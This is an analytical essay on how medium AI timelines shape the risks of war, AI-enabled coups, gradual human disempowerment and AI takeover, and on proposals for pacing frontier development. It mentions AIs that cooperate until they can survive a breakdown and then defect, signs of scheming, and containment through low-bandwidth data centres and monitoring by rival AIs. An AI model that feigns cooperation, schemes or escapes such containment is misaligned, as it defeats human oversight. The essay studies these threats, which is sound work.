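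In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that this threat could keep the peace. They propose a system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on Cold War nuclear deterrence. If one state bids aggressively for dominance in AI, its rivals sabotage its projects, if necessary by striking its data centres. Because every state expects this response, each should be deterred from trying.

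Deterrence of this kind requires each side to know what the other is doing. Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better training algorithm. A government might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and a country whose data centre is destroyed might not treat the attack as limited. In Dean's story, mutual sabotage leads to a blockade of Taiwan.

AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, even without superintelligence. Nuclear powers hide submarines at sea so that they can retaliate even if an attack destroys their other weapons. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make as much progress by 2040 as it would otherwise have made in a century. Navies plan submarines decades ahead, so they couldn't replace them in time. A country that could find all of its rival's submarines might be tempted to strike first, and the rival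 might be tempted to use its missiles before losing them.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) considers whether the greatest danger comes from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the race itself. A medium timeline prolongs the ambiguous period, so it is more dangerous if that period is the main threat. If the race is the main threat, a short timeline may be worse because leaders have only weeks to decide what a rival's breakthrough means.

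Short and medium timelines could carry similar risks of war. A short timeline looks more like one extreme crisis, and a medium timeline more like a series of smaller ones. One crisis with a 10% chance of war is about as dangerous as five with a 2% chance each, which together carry a 9.6% chance of war.

More time might let governments set up ways to check each other's claims and communicate during a crisis. The Perry World House papers argue that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI and suggest alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones. Governments would probably need years to agree on anything so new, and a medium timeline would give them those years.

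A longer wait therefore changes how a war might start, but there is little basis for saying whether it makes war more likely overall. No country has faced a rival that was about to build superintelligence, so historical rates of war can't settle the question. McAleese adds that war could make AI itself more dangerous. Governments at war would have strong reasons to use untested systems, so part of the danger of war is that it would raise the risk of an AI takeover.

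### A small group seizing power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and intelligence staff, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which they limit what a government can do. They can refuse an order, such as one to shoot at a crowd. And if a government badly harms the communities they come from, they can overthrow it or let others do so. The wider population can also protest or revolt.

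AI could remove each of these limits. Autonomous weapons don't have the family ties that can make soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd, and AI that monitors everyone's communications could help a government stop a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, if the government can control them, wouldn't build their own power bases or object on moral grounds. A president or the head of an AI company might then need the cooperation of a few dozen people instead of hundreds of thousands.

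Progress on alignment doesn't prevent AI-assisted coups and could make them easier. An AI that reliably does what its operator wants will help the operator stage a coup, unless its developers have trained it to refuse. Even in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a small group controls an aligned superintelligence.

If AI arrives soon, one company or government could gain a very large lead while few outsiders know what its AI can do. But armies and police forces would still consist mostly of people, so the group would need AI powerful enough to get around them to seize power. If AI arrives later, these forces may already depend on machines, and someone who gained control of those machines might not need superintelligence. An elected government could also seize power by gradually replacing officials who might refuse its orders.

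Time helps if people use it to pass laws before the armed forces automate. Governments could require human commanders for certain weapons, train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and let outside inspectors check that nobody has secretly made it loyal to one person. These rules would be much harder to introduce once a ruler no longer needed human soldiers.

Forethought estimates that the risk of an AI-enabled coup is slightly lower for 2035 than for 2027. That seems a reasonable guess about a moderate delay, but it isn't strong evidence, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. We can be more confident that a longer delay changes the form of the danger, from a sudden seizure of power by whoever has the best AI to the slow removal of people who could refuse to cooperate.

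### Losing influence step by step

In gradual disempowerment, people lose control without a coup or an AI plot. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave an early version of the idea. AI is good at pursuing measurable goals because it can try many strategies and keep those that work, but it's harder to train AI to pursue what people really want. For instance, a police department that used AI to reduce reported crime could end up hiding its failures and discouraging complaints. Investors could own shares in very profitable companies while their AI advisers manipulated them into thinking they had a say.

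Christiano thought people would correct such problems for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, since they really would be getting richer. He called this "going out with a whimper". His essay also describes a second danger, in which AIs that seek influence behave well until they can survive a breakdown of the systems people rely on, and then stop cooperating.

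Kulveit and colleagues developed the gradual part into an argument that needs neither a sudden advance in AI nor any AI that seeks power. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
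3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one leads to losses in others. A company with more money, for example, can buy more political influence.
6. People could eventually become unable to obtain resources or affect decisions, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

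Most people have money because someone needs their work. Wages make up about 60% of American output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI replaced workers, companies would have less reason to make what former workers want. A simplified model in the paper also suggests that falling wages could be a late warning, because wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task.

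States educate their citizens and give them rights partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite instead. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most taxes come from AI companies. Similarly, an ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of people to spread it, but this limit disappears if AI can spread ideas without people.

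Obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone a basic income, people can still buy things, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them. Owning shares may not protect people either. The paper cites English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Competition makes it costly for a country to refuse to hand decisions to AI. If giving AI control of most business decisions raised growth from 5% to 8% a year, a country that refused would, after ten years, have an economy about a quarter smaller than that of an otherwise equal rival, and less money for defence. Reversing the handover could be impossible. Christiano said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, the resulting system could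 easily stop them from taking back control.

### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

Christiano presented his two dangers as the most important problems if researchers fail at intent alignment, which means getting AI to try to do what its operator wants. An obvious objection is that if researchers succeed, a slow decline that nobody wants should be easy to prevent. Everyone could have an AI adviser that understands the economy and politics far better than they do, and it could tell them that they were losing influence and help them organise to stop it.

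Kulveit and colleagues reply that a society can drift away from what people want even while each AI follows its instructions. An honest AI adviser might tell a company's owner that replacing the managers with AI would contribute to everyone's loss of influence, but that the company will probably fail if its competitors replace theirs first. The owner then replaces the managers despite understanding the danger. People without jobs would also have weaker advisers than large companies, which can pay for much more computing power.

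This reply is a strong argument against the claim that alignment alone is enough, but it doesn't show that aligned AI would make little difference. Good advisers would make it hard for people to miss what was happening, which removes one of the main reasons to expect failure. They could also help competitors negotiate an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Kulveit and colleagues' own proposed remedies include AI delegates that represent people's interests, as well as better forecasting and bargaining tools. The remaining disagreement is about whether people could agree on limits before losing the power to enforce them.

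*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. But mass unemployment could lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still count, or cause enough unrest to disrupt investment and chip production. Gradual disempowerment therefore requires change that is fast enough to weaken people but smooth enough to avoid provoking either response.

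Estimates of the risk are personal judgements. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch made one of the most specific, which Kulveit and colleagues quote. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI after AGI and die out as a result, with four-fifths of that chance falling between 2030 and 2040. No model or survey supports a figure that high, and Kulveit and colleagues show only that such a process is possible.

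This danger fits medium timelines best of the four. More years of capable AI give companies and governments more time to replace people, so a long wait for superintelligence probably raises the risk in the meantime. But slow change is also easier to measure. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of the economy, the number of major company decisions AI makes, and how much of what people read and watch comes from it. If those numbers rose over ten years, governments could respond with taxes on AI or rules that keep people in charge of important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because the benefits of avoiding them grow as AI improves.

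### When the dangers of waiting outweigh the benefits

These dangers can also make one another worse. An epidemic could give a government an excuse to automate its police, and a cyberattack during a crisis could look like the start of a war. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a single decisive disaster with an accumulation of smaller ones that weaken markets, democratic institutions and people's trust in one another. A society weakened this way might not recover from a shock that it could otherwise have survived. If the four dangers do interact like this, adding up separate estimates for each would understate the total risk.

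McAleese guessed in 2022 that superintelligence built immediately would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by one percentage point. McAleese concluded from these figures that delaying superintelligence reduces the overall risk as long as other causes together add less than about 1% a year.

Waiting a year to build superintelligence is better if the yearly risk of catastrophe from other causes is below about 2%, which is a higher limit than McAleese's. Building it now would succeed 50% of the time, and waiting a year would raise that to 51% if nothing else went wrong first. If the yearly risk from other causes is h, waiting would succeed (1 − h) × 51% of the time, which is more than 50% when h is below about 2%. McAleese's simpler comparison counts every catastrophe during the wait as an additional loss, but in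 half of those cases AI would have caused one anyway.

The published estimates for biological attacks are well below that limit, because 1.5% a year is the risk of an epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths, not of an existential catastrophe. But the limit depends heavily on how much each year of safety research lowers the risk from AI. If a year of research lowered it by only a tenth of a percentage point, the limit would fall to 0.2%, and the illustrative yearly risk of 0.5% would make waiting harmful. Medium timelines therefore reduce the overall risk only if people use the extra years well.

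The calculation changes again if it includes ordinary deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon while the disease gets worse. He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. With McAleese's figures for the risk, building it now would give each person 700 more years on average, and waiting a year would give about 697. Acting now has a small advantage because some people would die during the wait even without a catastrophe, mostly from ageing and disease.

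## Slowing development on purpose to gain a medium timeline

Governments could delay superintelligence until the 2030s or later by limiting the pace of AI development. This delay would last only as long as the limits did, unlike a delay caused by AI being hard to build.

### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *AI 2027*, is the most detailed proposal for such a delay. It describes a world that could have superintelligence in 2030 but waits until 2040 because the United States and China agree to slow down. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

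This course is called Plan A, and it is meant as a recommendation, showing what its writers think should happen. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the US government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as the writers think they really would.

In the scenario, AI still can't fully automate coding in 2028, but it is the main topic of that year's presidential election. Kokotajlo sets out the new president's options in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The options are labelled with letters that resemble those of Greenblatt's earlier categories, but the definitions differ.

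| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Lets companies race at full speed |
| C | Slows down by a few months at most, so that it stays ahead of China |
| B | Does the same, but also sabotages Chinese AI |
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each side can verify |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut down frontier development |

Under Plan A, both countries first declare their AI chips and stop training new models, though companies can keep selling access to existing ones. Training resumes after long negotiations. Companies then have to publish their algorithms and training methods, so outsiders can spot dangerous practices and rivals can catch up. They keep the weights of their best models secret, because a hidden project could otherwise use them to start an intelligence explosion. Customer conversations also stay private.

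Neither country trusts the other, so the deal depends on verification. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, and inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Governments can find existing chips by looking for huge data centres and checking sales records, which the authors estimate would locate 98.5% of them. Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where devices show each country what the other's chips are doing. Alexander expects these devices to take one or two years to develop. The initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

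In the early 2030s the two governments set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause the increases at Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Companies keep these AIs in guarded data centres with too little bandwidth for them to copy themselves out, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour. Huge numbers of TED-AIs then work on alignment. If they haven't solved it by 2040, the pause can continue.

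If alignment is solved, governments give aligned AIs the final say over a few matters, such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The AIs then develop superintelligence. A mistake at this stage could be permanent, so the plan relies on people being able to tell whether an AI is really aligned.

Life would still change very quickly during the slowdown. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have jobs. Everyone would receive a share of the new wealth, but people could also gradually lose influence, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

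Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade. Arms control agreements often collapse, a secret project could slowly catch up using the missing 1.5% of chips, and better technology might eventually let a university train a dangerous AI. Waiting would also leave people without AI's help against other dangers, such as pandemics. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* concedes that Plan S would be better if a treaty were stable and more capable AIs did little to help with safety.

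They don't expect governments to follow their advice. According to 80,000 Hours, they give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that they also give a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Even if a deal had a 20% chance of happening, the chance of one that stayed intact for a decade would be only about 10%.

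### Where the 75% and 40% come from

In August 2026 the group published proposals that the United States could adopt without China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe four:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their best models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
2. Companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for making AI more capable. They have to publish the safety research, so they gain little by disguising other work as safety.
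3. Companies may use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research.
4. The government limits the risk that each company may take, for example to a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The fourth proposal relies on safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a company's AI is safe enough. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would examine these cases and estimate the risk. A company could advance quickly when its case was strong, but would have to slow down or withdraw a model if it found signs of scheming.

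Lifland and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which going from the Automated Coder (AC) to TED-AI takes 18 months at full speed. Assessors estimate a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at that speed, and about 40% under the safety-case system, if the United States stays ahead of China.

These numbers are judgements that Lifland and colleagues give "for the sake of example", and they say they are highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is. The 75% reflects their view that companies racing through takeoff would probably fail to align their AI. They lower it to 40% on the assumption that the United States has room for a delay of about a year, that competent assessors exist, and that companies use the time well. Nobody has tested a safety-case system on AI this capable. Other forecasters estimate a much lower risk to begin with, and a reduction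 from 10% to 5% would be a weaker reason to accept the drawbacks of a delay.

The monthly limit also depends on how long takeoff lasts. A 40% total risk shared equally among three companies over 18 months is about 0.9% per company per month, close to the proposed 1%. If the delay stretches takeoff to 30 months, the limit for the same total risk falls to about 0.6% per company per month.

### How the danger builds up

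The economist Li Gan turned this example into a mathematical model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at AC to 1 at TED-AI. The hazard, which is the rate at which catastrophe threatens at a given moment, is:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h(F) is the danger of running a model at level F, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability. They correspond to Bostrom's state and step risks. The pace of progress is dF/dt, and S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. If the hazard adds up to H over the whole takeoff, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to an H of about 1.39.

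At full speed, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of the 18 months, partly because progress accelerates. Computing power doubles every six months and better AI speeds up research, so AI covers the upper half of the capability scale in those three months. Gan also assumes that each unit of progress is nine times as dangerous at the end as at the start. Without this assumption, half the danger would still fall in the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start, about a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per month, to 1.20 at the end, which would mean a 70% chance if it lasted a month.

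The danger comes late because of what Gan assumes about takeoff, and a slower or steadier takeoff would spread the danger out more. But the model shows why a good safety record early in takeoff might be weak evidence of safety in the final months.

A pause right after AC is relatively safe because the AI that companies are running is still weak. Gan represents the safety-case system as a 12-month pause at that point, during which safety research continues at its usual scale. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, about 36% of that hazard remains after a year. Total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.49, the pause itself adds 0.02, and the resulting chance of catastrophe is 40%. Gan chose the 8.3% to produce this result, so the calculation isn't independent evidence for it.

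The model is more useful for showing what else the result depends on. The table applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause that starts right after AC, with development then resuming at its original pace. The risk without a pause is 75% in every case.

| Computing power during the pause | Safety research as productive as Gan assumes | Half as productive | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 57% | 67% | 76% |
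| Safety research keeps its usual share | 40% | 57% | 76% |
| Safety research also gets the share that made AI more capable | 15% | 38% | 76% |

What companies do during the pause matters as much as the pause itself. If companies use all their computing power to serve customers, researchers still learn by studying existing models, but only half as fast as usual.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can make things worse because people spend longer with each dangerous AI model. In that case, Lifland and colleagues' second proposal would raise the risk by about five percentage points in Gan's model. Requiring companies to use only older AI models for research would raise it by 17 points, because most of the delay would come near the end, when the AI models are most dangerous.

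### Whether a government can promise both safety and speed

A government might want to limit the monthly risk and also promise that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Gan calculates when it can do both, with a limit of about 1.6% per company per month.

Without any safety research, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If companies used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole job would take about 17. The government has 30 months, counting the original 18 and the extra year. But if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months aren't enough, and no policy can fulfill both promises.

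Gan also found a policy that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Companies spend the first year only on safety research. Their computing power quadruples in that time, so they can then repeat the original path of development with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. However, customers get no service for all 30 months, which makes this policy hard to imagine in practice. If the government could be sure that research was as productive as Gan assumes, companies could start serving customers again after seven and a half months, also with a risk of about 8%.

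Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so a government wouldn't know which case it was in. Gan also assumes that companies obey the rules, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once TED-AI arrives. The last assumption is especially optimistic, because people would still have to get safely from TED-AI to superintelligence.

The best time to pause is also uncertain. Lifland and colleagues consider time late in takeoff the most valuable, because smarter AIs can help with safety research. In Gan's main scenario, an early pause is better because what researchers learn protects people from every later model. Gan also tried a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. In that version, the best pause starts after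 about nine months and leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. Starting a few months too early therefore adds little risk, but in the main scenario a pause that starts after about month 16 raises the risk unless companies move more computing power to safety.

### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection is that China would catch up. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months, but they think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and use American algorithms, so their progress would slow too. *America First* also questions whether China would overtake the United States if only the United States slowed down. American companies have poor security as well, so a faster race might only give Chinese spies better models to steal.

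This is a good argument for a slowdown of several months, but not for one of several years, which would need China's cooperation. The estimate of a year is also uncertain, and a government that got it wrong might find out only after losing its lead.

Under an international deal, the worry becomes secret projects. *Plan A* calculates that a project with 1.5% of existing chips would need more than a decade to succeed. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about this and are still very uncertain. Monitoring large data centres also wouldn't be enough if Byrnes is right about a new paradigm that needs very little hardware.

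Another objection is that chips pile up during a slowdown. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a deal collapsed, companies might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A addresses this by making the new chips easy to destroy. China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. If the deal fails, each country destroys its chips to prevent that.

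This might prevent a sudden race, but would make any serious dispute extremely expensive. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disagreements before either side destroys the other's investments. A country might also hide some chips or refuse to destroy them.

In Gan's model, extra chips can even make a pause safer, because companies spend less time with each dangerous model once they resume. A year's pause right after AC lowers the risk by about five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. But this result assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the danger per month from new steps in capability. If people make more mistakes when they have less time to check each step, the extra chips could raise the risk instead.

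Pacing could also give regulators too much power. Assessing a safety case requires judgement, so a government could use the assessment to punish a company it disliked, and companies would press assessors to approve their models. Lifland and colleagues admit that fixed shares of computing power are harder to abuse, since they apply equally to every company and violations are easier to prove. They still prefer safety cases if the government can run the system well, because fixed shares slow safe and dangerous work alike.

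Supporters reply that a race also concentrates power, probably in one to three companies. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, and published research helps others catch up. These measures would weaken the leading companies, but governments would gain control over the supply of chips, so Plan A limits the power of companies more convincingly than that of governments.

Friedman's main objection is that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. Kokotajlo accepts that events won't follow the plan, but thinks governments will do better if they have worked out the details in advance. That is a good reason to prepare, though it doesn't make an agreement more likely to last.

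### Policy at the end of 2026

The shorter November forecasts create a problem for Plan A. Its deal takes effect around 2030, but Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to automate research in 2027, so the devices each country would use to check on the other might not be ready in time. American rules could start sooner. Lifland and colleagues think the government could impose a simple pause with little preparation. Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

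Slowing development on purpose has support inside the industry. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to prepare for international pacing, according to the think tank IFP. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in September and outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

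Amodei opposes a general pause, and his waiting period is much shorter than the nine months Lifland and colleagues suggest. On Gan's assumptions, a single three-month pause right after AC would lower the risk from 75% to about 66%. Amodei's rule would apply to each much stronger model, so the total delay could be longer, but companies could keep making progress with their older models during each wait.

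The United States and China have started to talk about AI. The Center for American Progress (2026) urged them to use a meeting in September to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the pace, though it didn't expect a treaty. That month the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

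No public agreement yet limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other's data centres. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures, which would be useful even if the two governments haven't decided to slow down. Without them, neither government could be confident that the other was keeping its promises.
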